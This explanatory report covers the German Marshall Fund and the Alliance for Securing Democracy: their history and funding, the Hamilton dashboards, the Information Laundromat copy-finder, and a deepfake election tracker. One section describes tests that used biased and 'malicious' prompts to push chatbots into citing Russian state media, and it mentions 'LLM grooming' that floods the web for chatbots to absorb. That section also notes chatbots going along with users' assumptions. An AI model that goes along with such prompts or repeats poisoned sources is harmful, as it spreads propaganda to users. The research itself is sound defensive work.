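# The German Marshall Fund and the Alliance for Securing Democracy on AI and technology

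## What the two organizations are and how they came to work on AI

The German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF) is a think tank in Washington that works on relations between the United States and Europe. From July 2017 to the end of 2025 it housed the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), a research and advocacy group that tracked attempts by foreign governments to interfere in democracies. Both worked on other subjects before artificial intelligence. ASD began by tracking Russian messaging on social media and later studied AI as a new means of deceiving voters. GMF's technology policy program, GMF Technology, grew partly out of ASD and also treats AI as a field in which the United States and Europe compete with China. On 1 January 2026 ASD left GMF and merged into the Institute for Strategic Dialogue-US (ISD-US), another research group, while GMF Technology remained at GMF.

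### A German gift to America

On 5 June 1947 the US secretary of state, George Marshall, gave a speech at Harvard proposing the aid program for postwar Europe that became known as the Marshall Plan. The German Marshall Fund (GMF) began as West Germany's thanks for that aid. In early 1970 Guido Goldman, who ran West European studies at Harvard and whose Jewish family had fled the Nazis, asked the West German government to mark the speech's 25th anniversary with a gift to his program. GMF's own accounts differ on how much he wanted. Its *History* gives the figure as $50,000, while an anniversary essay, *Creating a Transatlantic Bridge Builder*, gives it as about 3 million marks. They agree that the finance minister, Alex Möller, wanted to give much more. Möller suggested about 250 million marks. Goldman later proposed using the money to set up an American foundation that would bring people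 together and make grants.

The plan also needed goodwill in Washington, where President Richard Nixon mistrusted Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of détente with Eastern Europe. Brandt raised the idea with Nixon in person and noted afterwards that Nixon had welcomed it. All four parties in the Bundestag, the West German parliament, then voted for a smaller sum, 150 million marks. Brandt announced the gift at Harvard on 5 June 1972, exactly 25 years after Marshall's speech. Three million marks went to Goldman's institute and the rest to the new foundation.

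For its first decades, GMF mostly made grants. By 1977 it had spent more than $7 million on nearly 100 projects. It paid academic researchers and public broadcasters, and it provided the first funding for what is now the Peterson Institute for International Economics. In the 1980s it made small grants to democracy movements in Central and Eastern Europe. GMF gradually began doing its own research. It ran its first public opinion survey in 2002 and set up a program of resident policy fellows in the same decade.

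GMF has never stopped making grants. In 2024 it made 341, worth $8.7 million, through five funds that support civil society, mainly in Central and Eastern Europe, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. But most of its budget now goes to other things. Its audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) put total expenses for 2024 at $42.4 million, including $20.8 million for staff and $9.2 million for grants and other assistance.

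Alexandra de Hoop Scheffer, a French-Dutch political scientist, has led GMF since September 2024, first as acting president and from May 2025 as president. She is the first European woman in the post (Table.Media, *De Hoop Scheffer becomes new President of the German Marshall Fund*, 2025). GMF has its headquarters in Washington and offices in Berlin, Brussels, Paris, Warsaw, Bucharest, Belgrade and Ankara.

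Of the $49.7 million in income that the German Marshall Fund (GMF) recorded for 2024, $17.0 million was gains on investments, $13.6 million came from institutions and governments other than the US government, $10.3 million from private donors, $5.6 million from the US government and $2.9 million from contracts. The investment gains were largely changes in market value, so they make GMF's finances look somewhat stronger than they were. Its operations used $10.9 million more cash than they brought in that year, and GMF covered most of the gap by selling investments. It still held $162 million in investments at the end of 2024.

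The German Marshall Fund's *Our Donors* lists the European Commission, the Canadian foreign ministry and an anonymous donor as the top donors for 2024, each giving $1 million or more. Donors of smaller amounts include the German foreign ministry, NATO, Taiwan's representative office in Washington, the Open Society Foundations, and arms makers such as Northrop Grumman. Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm each gave between $10,000 and $99,999. Several of these donors have a direct interest in technology policy, which is relevant to GMF's proposals on export controls or regulation. GMF lists gifts by size and not by program, so the list doesn't show who paid for the work on AI.

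### ASD and its critics

ASD opened in July 2017, after US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA who sat on ASD's advisory council, said the group was filling part of a role that ideally belonged to a national investigative commission. Within weeks, its founders, Laura Rosenberger and Jamie Fly, released Hamilton 68, a public dashboard for following Russian influence operations on Twitter.

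The group's main subject was information manipulation, the deliberate and often covert distortion of what people see and read. It can mislead people without false statements, as when a website passes off an accurate article from Russian state media as independent local reporting. A late example appears alongside the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*. ASD researchers, contributing to an investigation led by the fact-checking outlet Factchequeado, found that Russian and Cuban state outlets were the source of two-thirds of what a Mexican journalism club's online magazine had published since April 2025.

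ASD documented such cases and published data. It also lobbied for policies, because it wanted governments to deter interference and make it costlier, in the wording of the German Marshall Fund's *Alliance for Securing Democracy*.

The advisory council gave the Alliance for Securing Democracy standing in Washington. Its members over the years included Michael Chertoff, secretary of homeland security under George W. Bush; Michael McFaul, Barack Obama's ambassador to Russia; Jake Sullivan, who had advised Hillary Clinton on foreign policy; William Kristol, a leading neoconservative commentator; and Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia. Josh Rogin, a *Washington Post* columnist, called the council a who's who of former senior national security officials from both parties.

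The journalist Glenn Greenwald criticized ASD in *The Intercept* in July 2017 as a political alliance between establishment Democrats and neoconservatives, the hawkish wing of Republican foreign policy. Peter Beinart defended the group in *The Atlantic* that year, arguing that its work was important for understanding Russia's involvement in American politics.

Greenwald was right that Kristol and Sullivan sat on the same council. He called this an alliance, while GMF called it nonpartisanship. It is less clear how much this matters to the research. A council whose members broadly agree about Russia may be slow to question a finding that Russia was behind something, but that does not show that any particular finding was wrong. Beinart's defense is also limited, because an important subject can still be measured poorly. The quality of ASD's evidence depends on how it chose the accounts and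 websites it tracked, and its council's politics are at best a reason to examine those choices more closely.

ASD soon expanded its work beyond Russia. By April 2022 it was publishing on China's role in the digital infrastructure of poorer countries. It came to employ specialists on China and the Middle East as well as Russia, and on hidden political finance, economic coercion, cybersecurity and emerging technologies. In announcing the merger, ISD (2025) credited the two groups with a record of countering Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. Russia declared GMF an "undesirable organization" in March 2018, which bars it from working in the country.

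### How AI entered the work

AI came into ASD's remit as one of those emerging technologies, and the 2024 elections made it urgent. The most obvious worry was deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that they appear to show something real. An example is a recording of a candidate admitting to a crime in words the candidate never spoke. Deepfakes overlap only partly with information manipulation, which is a kind of conduct rather than a type of media. A foreign government can distort a debate using only genuine articles, and a deepfake may come from a domestic campaign or a prankster.

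In April 2024 GMF combined ASD's technology specialists with the staff of an older program, GMF Digital, in a new unit called GMF Technology. GMF gave the unit three lines of research: AI and democracy, technology competition among the European Union, the United States and China, and coordination among allies. The unit worked on elections first, publishing a handbook with ASD on how US election officials could plan for AI-generated deception and use AI responsibly themselves. It also launched a tracker of election deepfakes and a trial of labels that record where an image came from. Its work on technology competition in the first year included testimony to the Senate banking committee on how export controls and investment screening could help the United States outpace China.

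GMF's technology work was a small part of a much larger institution. The whole Innovation division, which then contained GMF Technology and a program on cities, spent $2.7 million in 2024. The Democracy division, which included ASD, spent $14.3 million, though $8.7 million of that was grants and other assistance to outside groups.

GMF has since rearranged its programs. The site menu above its October 2026 article *A Tech Upgrade for Jamie Dimon’s Plan* lists the Technology Program under Innovation and Competitiveness, next to a program on economic competitiveness. The cities program has moved to External Relations. Democracy is no longer a main program heading, but GMF still lists it as a focus area, and two programs in the menu still have it in their names: "Strategic Democracy Initiatives," under External Relations, and the "Democracy and Security Network," under Transatlantic Security.

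Lindsay Gorman is the managing director of GMF Technology. The German Marshall Fund's *Lindsay Gorman* and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Lindsay Gorman* both listed her in that role in mid-2026. Gorman trained as a physicist and worked in the Biden White House, where she founded the AI cooperation strand of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum where officials from both sides coordinated policy. Since January 2026 she has worked with a more senior colleague, Penny Naas, who came to GMF after senior roles at UPS and Citigroup. Naas is senior vice president for innovation and competitiveness and leads all of GMF's technology policy work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Naas Named Senior Vice President and Brussels Office Director*.

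As the structure changed, the emphasis shifted toward economic competitiveness. The German Marshall Fund says Innovation and Competitiveness aims to strengthen the ability of the United States, Europe and their partners to compete economically. The visiting fellows it lists for the technology program include a venture capitalist, a former Amazon manager who worked on quantum networking, and a researcher on supply chains for quantum technology. GMF still works on AI and democracy, which remains part of Gorman's portfolio, but the colleagues whose main work was tracing foreign propaganda are gone.

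### The move to ISD-US

ISD-US and ASD announced their merger on 4 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 under the ISD-US name. By then, ISD had spent about 20 years studying extremism, terrorism, online harm and state propaganda. It works with independent sister teams in Britain, Germany and Jordan. Before the merger, the two groups had already built a tool for mapping Russian state propaganda networks, analyzed campaigns favorable to the Chinese Communist Party, and tracked how the Russian state broadcaster RT got around European restrictions.

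Leaders on both sides said the merger would strengthen their work. Sasha Havlicek, ISD's president, said it would combine expertise and technical capacity when the field "has been significantly weakened." David Salvo, ASD's outgoing managing director, called it a force multiplier for research, policy work and ties with civil society. They promised to combine threat monitoring with training and policy support, including for American state and local governments.

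ASD's mission and team, including Salvo, moved to ISD-US. Salvo told supporters that the move marked "ASD's end as a formal initiative," so ASD did not simply continue under a new host. Neither announcement lists the staff or tools that moved. ASD's old website stayed up under GMF's domain and will remain there "for the foreseeable future" as a resource and archive, according to a banner on the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Securing Democracy From Autocratic Interference*. The technology specialists whom GMF had moved out of ASD in 2024 were in a separate program by then, and that program stayed at GMF. As a result, both GMF and ISD-US now work on AI. ISD and ASD had recently studied how chatbots repeat Russian state propaganda from sanctioned outlets, and that research belongs with ISD-US.

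Neither announcement gives a financial reason, but in February 2025 the US government ended three of its awards to GMF, with $19.9 million still unspent. These awards made up about 90 percent of the US government grant money that GMF still expected to earn at the end of 2024. GMF linked the loss to USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Other grants stopped for a time and then resumed. By August 2025 management was cutting staff, professional fees and office space.

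Losing the three awards may have made GMF more willing to let ASD go, but that is a guess. The timing and Havlicek's remark about a weakened field are consistent with it, but nothing in the accounts ties the awards to ASD. ASD also had its own private backers, including the Hewlett Foundation, which had made a grant specifically to support it. Private money was still available for related work. The Packard Foundation's *German Marshall Fund of the U.S* (2025) recorded $600,000 over three years for GMF's "Security and Democracy Program," without naming ASD. GMF also entered 2025 with $84 million in financial assets available for general spending, so the lost awards did not by themselves force it to give ASD up.

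## Tools for tracking Russian messaging online

ASD's best-known tools were two dashboards, Hamilton 68 and Hamilton 2.0, which tracked what selected accounts and outlets published. A later tool, the Information Laundromat, searched the web for copies of articles, mainly from Russian state media. The reliability of each tool's results depends on its rule for deciding what counts as a Russian-linked account or as a copy.

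### How Hamilton 68 chose its accounts

ASD launched the Hamilton 68 dashboard on 2 August 2017 and named it after the Federalist Paper in which Alexander Hamilton warned of foreign meddling in American elections. ASD built it with the outside researchers Clint Watts, J.M. Berger, Andrew Weisburd and Jonathon Morgan. The top of the page showed tweets from official Russian outlets. Below that, charts ranked the hashtags, topics and links that about 600 other accounts had tweeted most over the previous 48 hours, and those rising fastest.

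The team drew the 600 accounts from three larger networks, each with thousands of members, according to the methodology the Alliance for Securing Democracy published that month. One network consisted of users who had pushed disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Another grew out of a group of openly pro-Russian users and their followers. The third contained accounts that seemed to use automation to boost other accounts in Russian influence networks.

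Researchers then scored the accounts in each network. An "influence" score measured how much others in the network reacted to an account, and an "exposure" score measured how much the account reacted to them. An "in-groupness" score compared an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it, to find the accounts most similar to the ones the team had started from. The full calculation could take months, so Berger and Morgan used machine learning to approximate it. The team also reviewed the final list by hand and estimated that it was at least 98 percent accurate, which left up to 12 accounts that might not belong.

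These scores measure similarity and attention, neither of which requires a tie to Moscow. An American who shared RT's view of the war in Syria and argued about it all day with like-minded users could score highly. ASD acknowledged that the list mixed accounts the Russian government probably controlled, "patriotic" pro-Russia users, and people influenced by those two groups, perhaps without knowing it. The 98 percent figure therefore refers to the accounts' relevance to a loosely defined network and does not mean that 98 percent of them were Russian.

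ASD kept its list of accounts secret. The independent Russian news site Meduza (2017) objected within a day of the launch. ASD answered that the accounts would change their behavior if it named them, and that it would not risk naming even one wrongly. About six months later, the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* added that it would be unethical to publicly link unwitting users to disinformation. That was a reasonable concern, but secrecy meant that no outsider could check whether the list was any good, while journalists were regularly quoting the dashboard's output.

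### #ReleaseTheMemo

In January 2018 Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had a memo alleging that the FBI had abused its surveillance powers, and their supporters used the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo to call for its publication. The hashtag surged on Hamilton 68, and major news outlets reported that Russian accounts were promoting it. Bret Schafer, then ASD's communications director, told the Associated Press that it was the most coordinated such effort since the dashboard's launch. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, asked Twitter and Facebook to investigate.

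The dashboard counted only tweets from the accounts it monitored, so it could not compare them with the rest of Twitter or show that Russia had made a hashtag popular. Even the top hashtags could have small counts. *A View from the Digital Trenches*, ASD's review of the dashboard's first year, published by the German Marshall Fund, gives figures for 24 September 2017, when American football players were protesting during the national anthem. The monitored accounts sent more than 26,000 tweets that day, and their top hashtag, #TakeTheKnee, appeared 106 times, or about four uses per 1,000 tweets.

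Russian trolls did join the memo campaign. Data that Twitter released about a year later contained more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign information operations, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) pointed out in a 2023 fact sheet. But ASD also noted there that its own analysis at the time had put the Russian-linked share of the activity at "a very, very small percentage." Most likely, the trolls joined a campaign that American conservatives were already running. The 5,000 mentions come from Twitter's data, so they don't show whether ASD had chosen the right 600 accounts for its dashboard.

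ASD blamed journalists and politicians for leaving out its caveats, and many did. The Daily Dot, which ran three stories based on the dashboard, later acknowledged that the dashboard had prompted a number of reports about Russia exploiting American news events. But ASD's own wording contributed to the problem. Its launch post, German Marshall Fund's *Hamilton 68*, said the team had aimed for "a representative snapshot" of Russia's English-language operations on Twitter, while its later guidance warned against treating the data as a representative sample of Russian-linked accounts. In 2023 ASD insisted that its methodology had never claimed the network represented "Russian bots," according to The Washington Times (2023). Yet the original dashboard page, reproduced in Racket News' *Hamilton 68*, had a section headed "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls."

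### What Twitter found, and what it proves

Outsiders could not see which accounts were on the list, but Twitter staff worked it out in late 2017 from the dashboard's requests for Twitter data. Of the 644 accounts they identified, 36 (5.6 percent) had been registered in Russia, and many of those belonged to or were associated with RT. Yoel Roth, who later became Twitter's head of trust and safety, thought the selection was arbitrary and tilted toward supporters of Donald Trump. According to emails quoted in The Daily Signal's *Twitter Knew a Democrat Attack on Devin Nunes Was False*, Roth proposed publicly rebutting the Russia story during the memo affair, but colleagues urged caution.

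These exchanges became public in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published them in the "Twitter Files," a series of reports based on the company's internal documents. In Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, Taibbi called the dashboard a scam that had passed off ordinary American conversations as Russian scheming. Several people on the list were angry to learn of it. The list included Joe Lauria, the left-leaning editor of *Consortium News*, and a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution.

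ASD replied that it had always said that many of the accounts were outside Russia and that some belonged to real people. It added that it had never shared the list in a way that could be used to silence anyone. It also denied that the dashboard simply relabeled conservative talk, pointing out that the accounts linked to RT more than any other site when they tweeted about Syria or Ukraine.

The 5.6 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because ASD had never claimed that most of the accounts were in Russia, and a Russian operative posing as an American has good reason not to register from Russia. The staff's broader judgment is more damaging, since they described most of the accounts as "legitimate people" and the list as "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots." Twitter had reasons to play down Russian activity on its platform, but it had account data that ASD lacked.

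The emails do not fully support Taibbi's accusation of fraud. ASD had disclosed in its first week that the list included unwitting users, which makes deliberate deception less likely. The thread that accompanied the article, Twitter Files' *MOVE OVER, JAYSON BLAIR* (2023), also warned that a third party had run the document searches and might have left material out.

ASD's account contains one important contradiction about how the team checked the list. In 2017 it said that the team had "manually reviewed the final list," and cited that review to support the 98 percent accuracy estimate. In 2023 it said the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts." The first review may have been partial, or the list may have changed afterwards, since ASD also described it as dynamic. Either way, the estimate had weaker support than readers in 2017 would have assumed.

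### Hamilton 2.0

ASD retired Hamilton 68 in December 2018, partly because of its discussions with Twitter. In September 2019 it launched the replacement, Hamilton 2.0, which tracked only sources openly tied to a government, and ASD published the list of accounts. At launch, the dashboard covered more than 140 Russian diplomatic and media accounts on Twitter, four state-sponsored news websites, RT's television news and two of RT's YouTube channels, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Alliance for Securing Democracy Launches Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard*. ASD later added Chinese and Iranian officials and state media.

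This removed the main objection to the first dashboard. Anyone could check that an embassy's account belonged to the embassy, and no private citizen was on the list. But Hamilton 2.0 recorded only what governments said openly, so it did not cover trolls, bots or fake local news sites, which had been the main reason for building the original. ASD used it for years, and in September 2025 its newsletter still drew on the dashboard for a weekly summary of the main themes from Russian officials and state media.

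### Finding copies with the Information Laundromat

RT's articles also appear on other sites under other names. Information laundering means republishing content, often from state media, in ways that hide its source. The European Union banned RT after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gave anyone who wanted to spread its articles there a reason to use other sites. Peter Benzoni of ASD developed the Information Laundromat, a free and open-source tool. It was a joint project of ASD, ISD and the University of Amsterdam, with funding from the European Media and Information Fund.

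A user enters an article's address, its title or a passage from it. The Laundromat runs the text through search engines, a news database called GDELT and, for longer passages, a plagiarism checker. It then scores each result with a method called Ratcliff/Obershelp matching, which finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then looks for further shared runs on either side of it, and so on. If M is the total number of matching characters and T the number of characters in both texts together, the score is

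2M / T

For example, an invented headline reads "Kyiv is losing," and a copy reads "Kyiv is now losing." Including spaces, the first has 14 characters and the second has 18, so T is 32. All 14 characters of the first headline appear in the second in two runs, "Kyiv is " and "losing," so M is 14. The score is 28/32, or 87.5 percent.

The method works well on lightly edited copies. Craig Silverman, a reporter who specializes in online manipulation, tested it on a near-copy of a news article, and it found the original with a score of 97 percent. In Silverman's review, GIJN's *Look Inside the Open Source 'Information Laundromat' Tool for Examining Website Content*, Benzoni suggests concentrating on sites that score 70 percent or more. Short or common phrases produce useless matches. The Alliance for Securing Democracy warns in the tool's documentation, *The Information Laundromat*, that a search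 for "Xi Jinping" will return many perfect scores and few relevant pages. Translation is a more serious problem, because a translated article shares few long runs of characters with its source and will score low. The same is true of a thoroughly reworded article, and AI has made both kinds of rewriting easy.

The Laundromat can also compare how websites are built to check whether the same people might run them. It sorts the clues into three tiers. *The Information Laundromat*, a guide from the investigative group Bellingcat, explains how each clue can mislead.

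| Tier | Examples of what two sites share | How unrelated sites can match |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | A Google Analytics ID, a security certificate | One marketing agency uses its ID for several clients, or a protection service such as Cloudflare puts many sites on one certificate |
| 2, moderate | Neighboring internet addresses, matching page descriptions | A large hosting company serves both sites |
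| 3, weak | The same publishing software or page styling | Both sites use WordPress or a popular template |

The tiers are only a rough guide. Bellingcat lists a site's domain ending, such as ".com," in the top tier while noting that it rarely proves anything alone. The bottom tier includes shared software identifiers that are almost never duplicated by chance, although Bellingcat says a genuine match can be significant. An investigator has to judge each match and look for others that support it.

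### RT's copies

For the 2024 US election ASD connected the Laundromat to Hamilton 2.0. Each day it searched for copies of recent articles from RT's English and Spanish sites and listed the websites that carried them. To keep out chance matches, it discarded results that scored 60 percent or less and required stronger matches from sites that appeared only rarely. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Guarding the US Election Against Russian Information Laundering* gives these thresholds:

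| Number of matches with RT articles | Average score the site needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Over 90% |
| 2 to 5 | Over 75% |
| 6 to 10 | Over 60% |
| At least 10 | Any |

A site with a single 87.5 percent match, like the invented headline, stays off the dashboard. With two such matches, its average is still 87.5 percent, but the site appears because the threshold drops to 75 percent. The lower threshold makes sense because a site that repeatedly matches RT is less likely to be doing so by accident.

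ASD, ISD and the University of Amsterdam had used similar thresholds in their joint May 2024 study, *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*. They ran RT articles through the Laundromat and found identical or nearly identical text on roughly 400 domains. In EU search results, they found 3,019 links to such copies on 316 domains. ASD's *New Information Laundromat tool used to analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions* describes some of the sites. *Man Stuff News* covered grilling and cars but took its world news almost entirely from RT. Other copies appeared on a site connected to a Christian ministry in Texas and on the website of Al Manar, the television channel of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah.

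This is good evidence that blocking RT's own website did not keep its articles out of Europe, but much weaker evidence of how many Europeans saw them. The Laundromat searches with an article's own words, so it will find copies that someone asking an ordinary question about Ukraine might never see. The counts also measure links and domains rather than readers.

A match also can't establish where a text came from, because two sites may both have copied a third. Nor does it show that a site coordinated with RT or meant to deceive anyone. ASD stated these limits and told users to treat the tool as a starting point, but it sometimes used the word "laundering" more loosely. ISD's *Information Laundromat tool detects banned Russian propaganda across hundreds of websites* (2024) acknowledged that sites often published the replicas openly. A site that credits RT is spreading its articles, and perhaps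 helping it evade sanctions, but it isn't hiding the source.

### AI in Russian campaigns

The announcement of the RT study has a heading about "AI-generated journalists," but the text beneath it describes only a fake byline, which doesn't require AI. *Kigali Daily News*, a supposedly Rwandan site, credited RT's articles on the Ukraine war to a local journalist who did not exist. The announcement gives a clearer example of automation on YouTube, where users got around a ban on RT's channels by having text-to-speech software read its articles aloud.

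By 2025, AI was a more regular part of the campaigns ASD helped study. ASD, ISD and four other organizations examined foreign interference before Germany's federal election in February. They reported in ISD's *Foreign Information Manipulation in the 2025 German Federal Election* that Russian-aligned campaigns had combined AI-generated content with bot networks and the impersonation of credible institutions. The main operations, which researchers call Doppelgänger, Storm-1516 and Operation Overload, had themes that included migration, economic collapse and election fraud. ASD also belonged to a consortium that reported AI-generated content in Russian and Chinese efforts to influence the Czech election that October.

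These findings show that the campaigns used AI, but not that AI made them more persuasive or changed any votes. The German campaigns also relied on methods that needed no AI, and RT's German service was still reaching audiences in Germany despite the ban.

### Chatbots that cite state media

Chatbots can also spread this material, because they search the web and cite what they find. ISD published the main study of this before the merger. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine. The press release (ISD, *Talking Points*, 2025) labels it an "ISD / AFP / CASM research project", which does not credit ASD.

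For each subject, ISD wrote a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support such a view. In one malicious prompt, the writer posed as a journalist and asked for a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. ISD put all 15 questions to the four chatbots in five languages, for a total of 300 responses. Analysts then checked whether each response cited Russian state media, or sites tied to Russian intelligence or covert operations.

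About 18 percent of the chatbots' answers cited Russian sources. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and Gemini the fewest. Language made little difference.

The rise from neutral to malicious questions fits other evidence that chatbots go along with a user's assumptions, but the test was small, with only five questions of each type, which were then translated. The malicious prompts also asked outright for examples or sources, so some of the increase may come from the request itself. A chatbot can also cite RT to report what Russia claims, without endorsing it. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, blurred this distinction when it described the 18 percent as responses with traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or links to relevant sources, because ISD had counted only the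 sources.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false narratives from the Pravda network 33.55 percent of the time (cited in University of Technology Sydney, 2025). The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Some researchers suspect that its purpose is "LLM grooming," or flooding the web with material so that chatbots will absorb or cite it. ISD found only two links to the network in the 300 chatbot responses it examined. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can repeat a claim without linking to the site that spread it. ISD said it lacked the data to tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

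In March 2026, after the merger, Joseph Bodnar of ISD, who had earlier held research posts at GMF, presented the results of these 2025 tests at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. He reported no new tests and said that newer models needed testing. At the same event, *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), FDD reported that 52 percent of responses in its own study had cited state-aligned propaganda. The two rates aren't comparable, because FDD had asked about Gaza and Taiwan as well as Ukraine, and had tested Claude but not Grok or DeepSeek.

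ISD had recommended that chatbot companies either block Russian state sources or label them clearly. Bodnar preferred labels and lower rankings, and argued that neither amounts to censorship. These measures are easy to apply to RT's own website but much harder to apply to copies of its articles. When ISD asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German about Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article each time but linked to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. A company checking links against a list of state media domains would have missed that one. To catch it, the company would have to compare the text with RT's, much as the Information Laundromat does.

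## Deepfakes and image credentials in the 2024 elections

In 2024, GMF Technology addressed faked voices and photographs, which text-comparison tools like the Information Laundromat don't help with, in two projects. Spitting Images, a public map of election deepfakes, was meant to show how common they were. In the other, newsrooms let readers check real photographs by attaching content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits.

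### Counting election deepfakes

The map's count begins on 1 September 2023, a month before Slovakia's parliamentary election. Two days before that vote, an AI-generated recording spread on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the election. Millions of people heard it despite fact-checkers' efforts to debunk it, according to *The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* (Gorman and Levine, 2024). In another fake, Šimečka seemed to talk about raising the price of beer. He lost, and *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025) recounts speculation that the deepfake had changed the result, though his loss alone does not show that it did.

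The German Marshall Fund (GMF) had launched the map by 10 October 2024, when the news aggregator AllSides (2024) carried a report on it. GMF's methodology, *Spitting Images*, limits the map to audio, video and images, which excludes AI-written text. An entry must show a politician's likeness, come from a candidate or party, or relate directly to an election. It must also have drawn international media coverage or a fact-check. When only a small local outlet had reported a deepfake, GMF's researchers looked for a second source, such as an expert analysis. They noted when people disputed that AI was involved, and they promised to delete any entry that proved authentic.

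Several deepfakes that spread the same story at about the same time count as one instance. Ten fake recordings released in one week, all claiming that a candidate had withdrawn, would add one to the total, the same as a single doctored image.

GMF used this method to find 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reported that 39 percent of elections since fall 2023 had featured a significant deepfake campaign. AI-generated audio appeared in 69 percent of instances, video in 55 percent and images in 20 percent. These figures total more than 100 percent because 44 percent of instances mixed media, chiefly audio and video. GMF correctly called audio the most popular tool, but if nearly all the mixed cases were videos with fake voices, only about a quarter of all instances were audio alone, like the Slovak recording.

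The count of 133 includes only deepfakes that journalists or fact-checkers noticed and that GMF's researchers then found. The team relied on Google news alerts and public databases, mostly in English, and added selected examples from media in other languages. The United States accounts for 36 instances, or 27 percent. GMF contrasted this with four for Britain's 2024 election, but the United States has about five times as many people and a much longer campaign. The 39 percent figure also depends on coverage, because an election with no entry may have had deepfakes that nobody reported in a language the team was reading.

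GMF's map can also miss deepfakes on WhatsApp. GMF found that many deepfakes started in WhatsApp groups, where researchers can't see them until a member passes them on. The map is also weaker on local races, which GMF added only when mainstream media covered them. Zommer's study of Mexico, in the report by Linzer and colleagues, found that AI played a smaller part in the 2024 campaign than many had predicted, but fake images and audio did affect candidates, particularly in local elections.

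Other groups counted different things. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body. Linzer and colleagues reviewed eight trackers, including Spitting Images and Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database.

| Count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Spitting Images | Election deepfakes since September 2023, with a campaign counted once | 133 |
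| IPIE | AI deepfakes used as disinformation in 50 countries' 2024 elections | 215 |
| Purdue database | Political fakes of any kind, including those made without AI, and real material that people called fake | Over 700 |

None of these totals is the true number of political deepfakes. Spitting Images is most useful for its examples from many countries, which show the kinds of deepfakes campaigns faced. It is less useful for measuring how often deepfakes occurred. Readers also can't use it to answer the question ASD was founded to study, because GMF's list of what the map records doesn't include who made each deepfake. A tracker of foreign interference in the 2024 US election, run by the research group DFRLab, is more useful for that question. It listed generative AI as a method in 39 of 90 incidents.

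### How much the deepfakes mattered

GMF said that many of the deepfakes, especially the images, were not necessarily believable, that their impact was uncertain, and that AI was used as much for artistic campaign promotion as for deception. Similarly, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases of AI use that the magazine *WIRED* had collected, CIVICUS reports.

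Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Much of their case rests on older research showing that votes are hard to change by any means. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

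I expect this to hold for most deepfakes that work like advertisements, but it is less reliable for fakes that pass for news or give false instructions.

In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. A call like that can do damage by keeping people from voting, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of Biden.

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that ran another of the eight trackers, also concluded that AI had a limited impact on the US election. It pointed out in *Part V* that every generative AI incident in its tracker had a matching fact-check. But the tracker collected news articles, so it would have missed a fake that fooled everyone. The researchers Linzer and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that people had overstated the risks in 2024, but warned against "premature triumphalism."

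GMF says it updates the map continuously, but in June 2026 the map's page, *Spitting Images*, still gave the total as 133 and still referred to countries that "will hold" elections in 2024. The map is best treated as a record of that period, and the technology has since changed. CIVICUS cites the autumn 2025 version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as a sign that fakes are losing their telltale flaws. GMF's remark about unconvincing images is therefore a poor guide to later elections.

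There are also more political deepfakes now. Schonauer (2026), writing in *In Focus*, summarizes a *Guardian* article reporting that a Purdue lab has cataloged more than 1,000 English-language social media posts with fake images or videos since the start of 2025. That number is for posts, so it can't be compared directly with GMF's 133 campaigns. Some of the fakes come from established parties. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad by the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm in which James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, seems to speak to the camera in a video he never filmed. In Hungary, the research institute Political Capital found that false AI videos could spread unobstructed, even as paid advertisements.

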